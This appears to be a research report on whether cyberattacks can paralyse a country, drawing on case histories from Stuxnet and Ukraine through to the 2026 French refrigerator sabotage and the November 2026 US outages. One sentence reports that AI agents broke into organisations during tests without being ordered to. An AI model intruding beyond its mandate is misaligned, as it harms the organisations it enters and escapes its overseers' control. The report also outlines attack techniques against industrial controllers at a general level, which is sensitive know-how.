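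Other scholars doubt that hackers can do as much as either side assumes. Lindsay and Kello debated this in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014). Jon Lindsay, who had studied Stuxnet in detail, pointed out that the American government had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the expertise that American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had. Iran's engineers had kept default passwords and ignored published flaws, but the attackers still needed years of planning and reconnaissance.

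Lindsay also argued that secrecy made the Stuxnet attack possible but limited how much damage its designers could attempt. They made it reduce the plant's efficiency over time rather than cause a catastrophic breakdown, because the operation would end once the Iranians discovered it. Cheaper expertise would reduce the cost of the next Stuxnet, but its makers would still have to stay hidden for as long as they wanted it to work.

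Lennart Maschmeyer generalised this in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argued that hackers, like spies and saboteurs, depend on turning somebody else's system against its owner, and therefore face a trade-off between speed, intensity of effect and control. An attacker who hurries may do little damage or lose control of the malicious software, while a severe and precise effect takes longer to prepare, which gives defenders more time to notice. He studied the five major disruptive operations against Ukraine in the years before the full-scale invasion and found that the trade-off had limited the strategic value of all of them.

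### Kello's answer to the sceptics

Lucas Kello's *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) appeared in the same journal issue as Gartzke's article. Kello thought scholars trained on Clausewitz were asking the wrong question. He argued that computer weapons widen the range of harm governments can do between war and peace, so an attack can matter a great deal without amounting to war or winning territory. In a later book he called this condition "unpeace". *Uneasy Unpeace*, the Belfer Center's review of that book, quotes his definition of the term as rivalry that falls short of physically destructive violence between states but does far more harm than peacetime competition should.

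Kello argued that the sceptics' test is too narrow, because harm short of physical violence can still weaken a country. He was not predicting a cyber Pearl Harbor. A review in War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*, praises his book for cutting through alarm about that scenario.

Lindsay answered Kello that blockades and sanctions had also caused civilian suffering without gaining much political influence, long before anyone attacked Estonian websites. Because hacking is a poor way to conquer or coerce, he argued, governments use it for things that need neither, such as spying, piracy and protest. He and Kello expected much the same pattern of attacks but disagreed about how much it mattered. Lindsay cited a study of rival states from 2001 to 2011, which found that their computer attacks on each other had been restrained and mostly regional.

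Kello had a stronger point about who uses cyberweapons. Gartzke's reasoning applies to governments that weigh gains against losses, but Kello argued that these weapons can also upset relations between states through accidents and misunderstandings, and by giving power to people whose aims differ from those of governments.

### Ukraine and Iran

Russia's war on Ukraine is a good test because Russia had skilled hackers, a strong motive and an army ready to exploit any advantage. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine that used the KA-SAT network. They also disabled tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. Gartzke would expect this timing, with a temporary failure just as the troops moved. But the attack had less military value than it first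 appeared to have. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, later explained that Ukraine's army had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite links as a backup.

In December 2023 hackers attacked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers, some of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company since at least that May. It also reported no serious effect on the army, which did not depend on the network. The hackers had prepared for months, but the disruption lasted a few days and Ukraine made no concession.

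Russian hackers had briefly cut Ukrainian power in earlier years, but from October 2022 Russia attacked the grid with missiles and drones, which destroyed equipment and could be used night after night. A government that is already bombing power stations has little need to hack them. In *Making Strategic Sense of Cyber Power* (2013), written for the US Army War College, the strategist Colin Gray expected computer attacks to matter mainly as support for other forces, and the war largely fits that view. The war is weaker evidence about a state that cannot reach its enemy with missiles.

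During the 2026 war, Iran had no means of exploiting a blackout on the American mainland, so Gartzke's theory implies that it had little to gain from paralysing the United States. But Iran was already under attack, so fear of starting a war could no longer restrain it, and its leaders might have wanted revenge or hoped to make the war unpopular with American voters. No attack paralysed the United States. That fits Gartzke's theory, but the result would have been the same if Iran had wanted to launch such an attack and been unable to. The war therefore doesn't show whether Iran lacked the motive or lacked the access and the ability to do damage on that scale.

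### Volt Typhoon

Since 2023 the strongest evidence that a government might want to attack American infrastructure has come from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand disclosed it on 24 May 2023. It had been breaking into organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases, since mid-2021. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the victims were in communications, utilities, transport, construction, shipping, government and several other sectors.

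Early in 2024 American officials reported that the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. It used the networks' own administrative tools, which made its activity hard to tell from ordinary maintenance. In December 2023 the FBI had disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to disguise its connections.

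Nobody outside China has shown what the access was for, so officials have had to infer it. Microsoft concluded with "medium confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, went further, telling a House committee that China planned to attack civilian infrastructure to cause panic and weaken the American will to resist, according to *FBI*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice that cites Reuters.

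China might attack American infrastructure to delay ships and aircraft during an invasion of Taiwan, or to break the will of the American public. The scholarship on coercion supports the first motive much better. Delaying American forces would be a sensible use of a temporary failure, but trying to break the public's will would repeat Japan's miscalculation of 1941. The two plans might involve the same ports and power lines, however, and a Chinese planner could believe in both. *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that Lorna Mahlock, an American cyber commander, expected others to imitate the hacks.

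China denies the accusations. Its foreign ministry called them extremely irresponsible and accused the United States of carrying out cyberattacks itself. The denial carries little weight against technical evidence from several governments and companies, but the purpose of the intrusions is less certain than the fact that they happened. Bamber and Shelley's incident record lists data theft and hijacking but no disruption, and many of the targets would interest any spy. Governments also prepare attacks that they never launch. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had planned to disable parts of Iran's power grid, air defences and communications if nuclear talks failed, and had shelved the plan, called Nitro Zeus, after the 2015 agreement.

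The evidence that China intended more than spying has grown since. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the indirect remarks as a tacit admission and a warning. If they were right, the access could still serve as a threat after it was exposed, because American officials could not be sure that they had found all of it.

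On 28 October 2026 researchers at the telecoms company Lumen announced that the group had been running a second hidden network, which they named Silent Train. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that the group began building the network before the 2023 takedown and relied on it more heavily afterwards. The group assembled each route to a victim from hijacked devices, then dismantled the route. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, adds that Lumen had notified hundreds of victims and linked the group to at least four zero-days. Gartzke had predicted that strong states would be best able to "reveal and replace" a capability after losing it, and China appears to have replaced its lost network in this way.

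Most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen read this as preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Pacific, but the types of target fit espionage equally well. Reported intrusions at utilities are harder to explain as ordinary spying. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that utilities and Energy Department facilities had been affected. Officials quoted in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) still said the purposes were both to gather intelligence and to be able to cut power or close ports in a conflict.

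Volt Typhoon therefore makes it more credible than it was when Panetta spoke that China would have a motive for such an attack in a war over Taiwan, but it adds little support for a motive in peacetime. China has apparently held some of this access for years without using it to break anything, and the access would lose much of its value if China used it before the war it was meant for.

### Criminals, extremists and accidents

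All these arguments about gain depend on the attacker being a government with political aims. Criminals want money, and ransomware gangs have solved several of the problems that make coercion hard for states. They strike first, so the victim knows they are not bluffing. They offer a key that undoes the damage, which gives the victim a reason to pay. Cryptocurrency lets them collect payment anonymously. Their demands are also small compared with a change in foreign policy, and a company can meet them within hours.

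Criminals also have little use for national paralysis, because a gang needs victims who can pay and does not want an intelligence agency hunting it. In May 2021 the gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which responded by shutting down a major fuel pipeline in the eastern United States for several days. The gang then announced that it wanted money and had no wish to cause problems for society, and it soon closed down under pressure. Its interest in profit had not prevented the disruption, and many gangs, each pursuing its own ransom, could do more harm together than any of them intended.

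Gartzke treated terrorism as a form of coercion, in which a weak group spreads fear to make a government change its behaviour. He doubted that computer attacks would help, since people react to a power cut or a locked bank account with anger or resignation rather than terror. This is plausible for groups with demands, but it does not apply to a group that wants mass death or the collapse of industrial society for its own sake. Gartzke came close to this case in a footnote on vampires and zombies, which threaten whole societies because harming people is itself the reward. Such a group would lack the ability to attack rather than the motive, so help from an AI model would matter more to it than to a state that already employs experts.

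A government's reasons for restraint cannot prevent accidental damage. Russian military hackers aimed NotPetya at Ukraine and released it through a Ukrainian accounting program, but it copied itself into the networks of multinational companies. It caused damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion, some of it in Russia. AI agents have since broken into organisations during tests without anyone ordering them to.

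## Physical damage: what hacking has done to power, water and industry

Over the past twenty years, hackers have got into control systems many times but have seldom broken anything. In his 2012 speech, Panetta moved directly from intruders inside these systems to derailed trains, as though getting in were most of the work.

### Why getting in is easier than doing damage

In November 2023, Iranian hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers took over controllers at several American water utilities. *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques*, in the French engineering publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur, reports that the devices were reachable from the internet and used default passwords. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* reports that the hackers displayed pro-Palestinian messages on the controllers' screens. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, staff turned off the affected controller and ran the pumps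 by hand.

The hackers would have had to understand the process before they could poison or flood anything. A controller stores the state of a plant as a list of numbers. An intruder who finds the value 350 in the list cannot tell whether it is a temperature, a flow rate or a valve position, or which new value would do harm. That information is in engineering drawings and in what the staff know, and it differs from one plant to the next.

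The attacker must then get past protective equipment. A protective relay disconnects a power line or generator when the current or frequency leaves its safe range. A relief valve opens under excess pressure regardless of the computer's commands. Refineries and chemical works add safety controllers, which are separate computers used only to shut the process down when a reading becomes dangerous. An attacker who pushes a plant towards danger is therefore likely to trigger a shutdown, which costs the owner money but does little physical damage.

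The staff are the last obstacle to an attacker, because they can go to a substation and close a breaker by hand, or stop a pump at the pump. The attacker has to work faster than they do or keep them from noticing.

These obstacles make it easier to interrupt a process than to wreck it. Controllers have a stop command, and safety equipment also stops the process when something may be wrong. Most real attacks caused temporary interruptions, and few did lasting damage.

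### Aurora and Stuxnet

On 4 March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that commands alone can destroy a heavy machine. In the Aurora test, they attacked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator connected to a grid. A generator must turn in step with the grid's alternating current, so a circuit breaker should connect the two only when they match. The engineers reprogrammed a protective relay to open the breaker and close it again once the generator had drifted out of step. Each time, the grid wrenched the rotor back into line. The machine shook, threw off parts, began to smoke and was ruined within about three minutes. The engineers had paused between jolts to inspect it, so a real attacker could have destroyed it faster.

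The test showed much less about how hard this would be for an outsider. The engineers knew the machine's settings and had free access to its relay, and no operator was trying to stop them. Utilities can also fit a device that prevents a generator from reconnecting when it is out of step with the grid.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-documented case of hackers choosing a particular kind of damage and achieving it. The Natanz plant had no direct internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on USB drives. It spread to about 100,000 computers, but it checked for the exact arrangement of equipment at Natanz and left other machinery alone. At Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators recordings of normal readings.

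Judging by international inspectors' counts, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz out of service around the end of 2009. It replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran's spare centrifuges limited the harm, as did the wish of Stuxnet's designers to stay hidden. Stuxnet was built on such detailed knowledge of Natanz that it was useless against any other plant.

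### Ukraine's power and heat

Ukraine has suffered the only confirmed blackouts caused by hacking. Western governments blame them on Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian regional electricity company watched hackers move their cursors and open circuit breakers. The hackers struck three companies that afternoon and disconnected about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers (a customer is usually a household or business, so the number of people was higher). They had got in through email attachments and had studied the networks for at least six months. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that relayed commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with bogus calls so that customers could not report the outage.

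Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. The hackers had not damaged any transformers or lines, but they had destroyed much of the remote control system, and more than two months later workers still had to operate some breakers in person. A utility with fewer field staff and more automation might have taken longer to restore power.

A year later, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, hackers cut power at a transmission substation north of Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for roughly an hour and a quarter, until engineers again restored it manually. The hackers used Industroyer, a program that sent commands directly to the substation's equipment in its own protocols, so they didn't have to operate the controls by hand. One component was meant to freeze the protective relays. Dragos, an industrial security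 firm, later concluded that the attackers wanted engineers to restore power to lines that had lost their protection, which could have damaged equipment and caused a much longer outage. The component failed because its programmers had written the relays' network addresses backwards.

In April 2022, during the full-scale invasion, Ukrainian defenders found a newer version of Industroyer inside a regional power company and removed it before it could cut the power. A Ukrainian official estimated that about two million people would have lost electricity. Sandworm did cut power that October, by tripping breakers at a substation while Russian missiles were hitting the grid. The security firm Mandiant investigated and thought the hackers had been in the control system for up to three months. They used the control software's own functions, so they didn't need to write a specialised program. Neither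 Mandiant nor Ukraine published the number of customers affected or the length of the outage.

The longest loss of service came from a less famous attack in January 2024, when hackers sent false commands to heating controllers in Lviv and more than 600 apartment blocks lost their heating for about two days in freezing weather. Dragos found that the hackers had probably entered through a router about nine months earlier. Two days without heat is dangerous for old or ill people, and this attack came closer to threatening lives than any other on Ukraine.

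### Triton and the safety controllers

At the Petro Rabigh petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, hackers installed a program called Triton on Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which are designed to prevent accidents. Triton would let the hackers change the controllers' instructions while the plant was running. With the controllers disabled, a further attack on the process itself could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas.

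The controllers shut down part of the plant in June 2017 and again on 4 August. Each controller runs the same calculation on three processors and compares the answers. The hackers' code made the processors disagree, and the controller treated that as a fault and stopped the process. Staff did not recognise the June shutdown as an attack, and found the code only after the August shutdown. Investigators think the hackers first entered the company's network in 2014. In 2022 the United States charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

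Nobody has established whether the Triton hackers meant to kill anyone or were preparing for a possible later attack. They failed because of a programming mistake and because the controllers shut down by design whenever their processors disagreed. Triton is the strongest evidence for the premise that hacking can cause physical damage, since people with the skill to disable a plant's safety system tried to do so. It also shows that three years of access may not be enough to succeed.

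### Oldsmar, an alarm that shrank

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that his cursor had moved by itself and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants add small amounts of sodium hydroxide, or lye, to make drinking water less acidic, but large amounts can cause burns. The operator restored the setting at once. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to poison the water supply of about 15,000 people, and Oldsmar became a standard example of the threat from hacking.

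Even by the sheriff's account, the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone, and other checks would have caught the change. In 2023 the former city manager said the operator had probably made the change himself by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. There may still have been a hacker, but an unconfirmed case is weak support for warnings about poisoned cities.

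### Poland, December 2025

In Poland, staff mistook a real attack for an accident. On the morning of 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

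At each wind or solar farm, the hackers entered through a combined firewall and remote-access device that did not require a second proof of identity. Many of the controllers inside still had default passwords. The hackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, making them restart endlessly. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the hackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

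At the large heat plant, someone had been stealing passwords and studying the industrial systems since the spring, though CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same group. On 29 December the hackers released a wiper across the network. Security software had planted decoy files and blocked any program that began to alter them. The software stopped the wiper after it had started on more than 100 machines, and stopped a modified version later that day.

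The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a senior minister said at the time that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings support a more cautious claim. The hackers tried to destroy data on the plant's computers, which might have forced the plant to close, but the investigators reported no command to stop the boilers or turbines.

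Hackers did stop a turbine that morning, at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The staff blamed engineers doing maintenance there and told CERT Polska about the failure only for information. Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

The hackers had started from a wind farm. It had a cellular router on a private mobile network, which the grid company used to communicate with its equipment. Any device on the network could contact any other, and from 18 December the hackers searched it until they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. They spent a week mapping the plant through that controller. They failed to log in to the firewall, but on Christmas Day they connected to three of the Siemens controllers that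 ran the machinery.

On 29 December the hackers put the controllers in stop mode and locked them with new passwords, which shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system. At about 7:30 a.m. the operators began resetting the controllers and restoring their programs from backups, while the hackers were still in the network. The outage was short and no customer lost heat or electricity. The hackers also tried to reach some motor drives but used the wrong network port, which CERT Polska attributed to incomplete reconnaissance.

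In July 2026 officials formally attributed the campaign to Russia's Federal Security Service, although CERT Polska did not say who attacked the smaller plant. The Hacker News (2026) had reported that the security firms ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence.

The Polish hackers took eleven days to get from finding the private network to stopping the turbine, far less time than Sandworm needed in 2015. But the turbine stopped only briefly, and customers did not notice. The staff had working backups and knew how to use them.

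### French refrigerators, October 2026

The attack on French food shops is the first recorded hack to cause physical effects at hundreds of places in one night. On 11 and 12 October 2026, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites, mainly supermarkets. French authorities counted at least 15 fires. Techniques de l'Ingénieur puts the food losses at several tens of millions of euros.

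Commercial freezers warm themselves briefly to melt the ice that builds up inside. Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța*, which draws on *Le Monde*, says the hackers extended this defrost cycle from one hour to eight, which also delayed the alarms. At a supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, the attack probably began at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the storage area flooded. The cold room had reached 50°C and set off a sprinkler. The attack fits Rid's description of computer attacks as parasitic, since the hackers used heat that the freezers were built to produce.

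The one store for which details are public recovered quickly. The manager of an Intermarché in Normandy found freezers at 40°C in the morning and had the equipment running again later that day, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. He threw away €3,000 worth of food and expected to need nearly a week to restock. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* reports much larger losses of €270,000 at two stores in Alsace.

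On 21 October Vincent Strubel, director of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told the Senate that the attack resulted from elementary failings, such as devices connected directly to the internet and weak passwords. According to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, he added that the hackers had not used the published flaws that outside analysts had linked to the attack. First reports had suggested a more sophisticated break-in. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) quoted a source close to the prime minister who said ANSSI had found a flaw in software from a Danish supplier, Danfoss. Danfoss said most of the affected controllers were old models that no longer received updates. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* reported in November that the exact method was still not public, so Strubel's account may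 need revising.

On 9 November France blamed the fridge attacks on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the same group as CyberAv3ngers. The evidence includes traces of Farsi and infrastructure that the unit had used to scan other industrial equipment (Martin, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, 2026). Several intelligence services back the French report, though much of their evidence is secret. Iran had not officially responded by that evening. In about three years, the group had gone from putting messages on water utilities' screens to setting fires in shops. French officials regard the fridge attacks as the first large-scale cyber sabotage on their territory (Al-Monitor, *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*, 2026).

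The hackers also struck Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants that night, causing moderate disruption. In early November another wave of attacks on refrigeration reached at least 11 European countries and three sites of the French blood service. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* says that staff at the blood service noticed the rising temperatures quickly and corrected them.

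### The cases compared

| Case | Known preparation | People who lost service | Hours to recovery | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, 2007 | Laboratory test | None | Generator ruined | 0 |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Years | None outside the plant | Months | 0 |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least 6 months | About 225,000 customers | 1–6 | 0 |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Months | Part of Kyiv, about a fifth of its demand | About 1¼ | 0 |
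| Triton, 2017 | About 3 years | None outside the plant | Not published | 0 |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Up to 3 months | Not published | Not published | None attributed to the hacking |
| Lviv heating, January 2024 | About 9 months | More than 600 apartment blocks | About 48 | None reported |
| Poland, wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least 3 weeks | None | Not published | 0 |
| Poland, smaller heat plant, December 2025 | 11 days | None | Short, no figure | 0 |
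| France, October 2026 | Unknown; related scanning from April | Customers of about 700 sites | Same day at one store, nearly a week to restock | None reported |

Attackers mostly spent months preparing effects that lasted hours. More skilled attackers did not reliably do more harm to the public. The people behind Stuxnet and Triton were the most capable in the table, but no household lost anything because of them. The French attack seems to have needed the least skill, yet it reached the most sites.

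The 2015 blackout also shows how far the recorded damage falls short of catastrophe. Even if all 225,000 customers had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. That is consistent with GovAI's estimate that a $100 billion blackout would take about ten thousand times more disruption. The French food losses are thousands of times smaller than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

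Ten cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and the sample is biased because companies and governments keep many incidents secret. In 2014 Germany's information security agency reported that hackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks by preventing a blast furnace from shutting down properly, but it never named the plant, so outsiders could not check the report. CERT Polska could reconstruct the attack on the smaller heat plant only because one router had kept its records after the hackers reset it. TechRadar mentions, without details, a British power plant that Iranian hackers are said to have taken offline for several days in August 2026. If investigators confirm this, it will be the longest power station outage caused by hackers on record.

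Capable governments may also be refraining from attacks they could carry out. Volt Typhoon has apparently never used its access for sabotage, so the table does not show what it could do. The table also leaves out attacks that destroyed only data, including NotPetya, which caused more financial damage than everything in the table combined.

### Why the record may understate the danger

Until recently, attackers had to study each plant separately, so learning to attack one did not help them attack others. Stuxnet's makers, for example, studied one enrichment plant in great detail and could not use that knowledge elsewhere. The hackers who attacked France needed to learn only one setting, which worked in about 700 places because retailers had bought the same few kinds of controller. Shops and their contractors had connected the controllers to the internet to check temperatures remotely.

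Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 19 August, less than two months before the attack, a scan found 3,726 Danfoss controllers of one type reachable from the public internet. That month, researchers at the security firm Claroty showed at a conference that a hacker could use such a controller to stop the cooling while displaying false temperatures. Attacks still followed in October and November. Many owners cannot simply install a patch. Danfoss stopped supporting one of the affected models in 2016 and another in 2021. According to Dragos figures cited by Báo Mới, 26% of the industrial security advisories issued in 2025 came without a patch or workaround from the manufacturer.

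Poland had a similar weakness that nobody could see from the internet. CERT Polska found that other Polish organisations commonly configured their private mobile networks the same way, and believes the practice is widespread abroad. A hacker who gets into one wind farm could therefore reach other companies' equipment without breaking into each company separately, and the same default password may work at many of them.

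Manual repair also gets harder as the number of sites grows. Ukrainian crews could drive to 30 substations in an evening, and every French supermarket had a manager who arrived in the morning. Wind farms and small hydroelectric plants often have no staff on site, and a company with hundreds of them could not visit them all in a day.

Dangerous processes are still better protected than freezers, because their engineering varies more and they have independent safety equipment. But manufacturers sell safety equipment in standard models too. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants around the world use Triconex controllers like the ones at Petro Rabigh. An error in the hackers' own code helped stop the attack there, and a more careful team could avoid such an error.

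## Nationwide paralysis: how far outages spread and how people cope

A cyber Pearl Harbor would have to go much further than the attack on French refrigerators and stop a whole country's power, transport, payments and hospitals long enough that the country ceased to function. No hacker has done this, but storms, engineering mistakes and faulty updates have shut down very large systems. Those failures are the best available tests of whether outages can spread across a country and whether they would paralyze it.

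Accidental outages are an imperfect test of what a cyberattack could do. After an accident, everyone involved wants the system working again, but an attacker could choose the coldest week of the year, destroy the backups first and strike again while engineers were making repairs. Accidents are therefore better evidence of how far a failure would spread than of how long a determined enemy could keep it going.

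### Shared software and physical dependence

If thousands of organisations run the same program, a single flaw or bad update can stop them all within minutes, wherever they are. Using a different product protects against this, so one shipping company may be unable to operate while its competitor across the harbour works normally.

When the power fails, many water pumps, petrol pumps, card terminals and traffic lights stop too. Mobile phone masts fail when their batteries run out, and hospitals rely on generators that need refuelling. These physical failures usually stay within a region, but people there cannot switch to another supplier. On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across eight American states and Ontario, cutting off about 50 million people. Power lines had sagged into overgrown trees, and a software bug had disabled the alarms in a control room. Cleveland's water pumps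 had no backup power, so many residents lost water too.

Gas and power systems can also depend on each other. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas disabled gas wells and power stations. The grid operator ordered emergency power cuts, some of which hit equipment that supplied gas to the power stations, reducing generation further. In a University of Houston survey, 69% of people on the Texas grid reported losing power, for an average of 42 hours, and 49% reported losing running water.

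Hackers have used shared software to cause damage worldwide, but they have never set off a large cascade of physical failures. The blackouts they caused in Ukraine did not spread beyond the substations they switched off.

### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update

NotPetya is the best-documented attack on that scale. On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers released the wiper through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The wiper then spread without human help, using an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency and passwords it collected from each infected computer. Microsoft had patched the flaw three months earlier, but NotPetya could still use the collected passwords to infect patched machines.

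Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (*Wired*, 2018) reports that the attack hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies, two airports and more than 22 banks, as well as cash machines and card payments. By one estimate, it wiped a tenth of all computers in Ukraine. No other cyberattack has come as close to disrupting a whole country at once, yet the electricity stayed on and the government kept functioning. Nobody has publicly confirmed a death from the attack.

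The Danish shipping company Maersk lost nearly its entire computer network. Staff took bookings by hand while technicians rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and the company's chairman said that shipping volumes had fallen by only 20%. The data Maersk needed to rebuild the network survived only on a computer in Ghana that a local power cut had happened to disconnect before the attack. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, out of a total that the White House put at more than $10 billion.

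The failure of 19 July 2024 reached more organisations and was an accident. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update to software that watches for intruders. The update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The software then tried to read memory it should not have, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

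CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers could not download the fix, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Nearly all of them were working again after about ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated that the largest American firms, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

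CrowdStrike's customers recovered with their data intact. A hostile update with the same reach could have wiped the disks, as NotPetya did, and most victims would not have had a surviving copy like the one Maersk found in Ghana. The hackers behind NotPetya spread it through updates from the small Ukrainian software company that made M.E.Doc, though getting a hostile update past a security company's checks would be hard. The two cases are good evidence that an outage can spread widely, but weaker evidence that it can paralyse a country, because shared software failed in thousands of organisations while the physical systems around them mostly kept working.

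### The outages of November 2026

Three failures in the United States within five days revived talk of nationwide paralysis. The first began on 12 November, when Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), Microsoft traced the outage to a defect that had entered its network gateway servers in July. A routine transfer of Teams traffic overloaded the gateway when about 14% of its capacity was already out of service. As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, until more than 80% were unresponsive.

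Users in 74 countries reported problems, and Britain's National Health Service could not use email or Teams for much of a day (Infobae, *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones*, 2026). Accounts of the duration differ, but risk analysts at CyberCube counted about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in all (Howard, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, 2026).

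On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States for between four and five hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had "forced it through" when a new router would not configure properly on a flawed fibre line. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the router flooded the network with messages. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

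Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA did not attribute all of them to the ground stop. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came. Controllers and pilots landed them safely using the radio and radar that still worked.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble processing transactions on 16 November. It blamed a software bug, and payments were posting normally again by that evening, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Customers of other banks also noticed delays, but JPMorgan said this happened only in their dealings with Chase, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*.

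None of the three failures was caused by an attack, and investigators found no common cause. Microsoft described an upgrade to network capacity, the FAA was replacing an ageing copper line, and Chase had released new software for a purpose it did not explain. As far as is known, this was ordinary maintenance, which does not support VandeHei and Allen's suggestion that most of the month's failures came from attempts to secure systems.

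Of the three cases, the ground stop best supports those who fear paralysis. One device at a remote site disrupted air travel across a continent, and a hacker who controlled that device might have caused the flood deliberately. But engineers stabilised the network within hours by blocking traffic from El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA also disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. An attacker would then have needed another way into the network to cause a second flood.

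### Do people panic?

Many versions of the paralysis scenario include looting, panic and the collapse of public order. Sean Lawson, who later criticised the 2026 exercises, disputed this in a working paper, *Beyond Cyber Doom* (2011). He drew on disaster sociology and the history of war and technology to argue that societies are more resilient than military and disaster planners often assume. A revised version, *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), presented the scenarios as the latest form of an old Western fear of technology out of control.

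The sociologists behind this argument had been interviewing disaster survivors since the 1950s. Lee Clarke summarised their findings in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). People rarely panic even in great danger and usually help one another, including strangers. On 11 September 2001, for example, most people below the burning floors of the World Trade Center walked down the stairs calmly and escaped.

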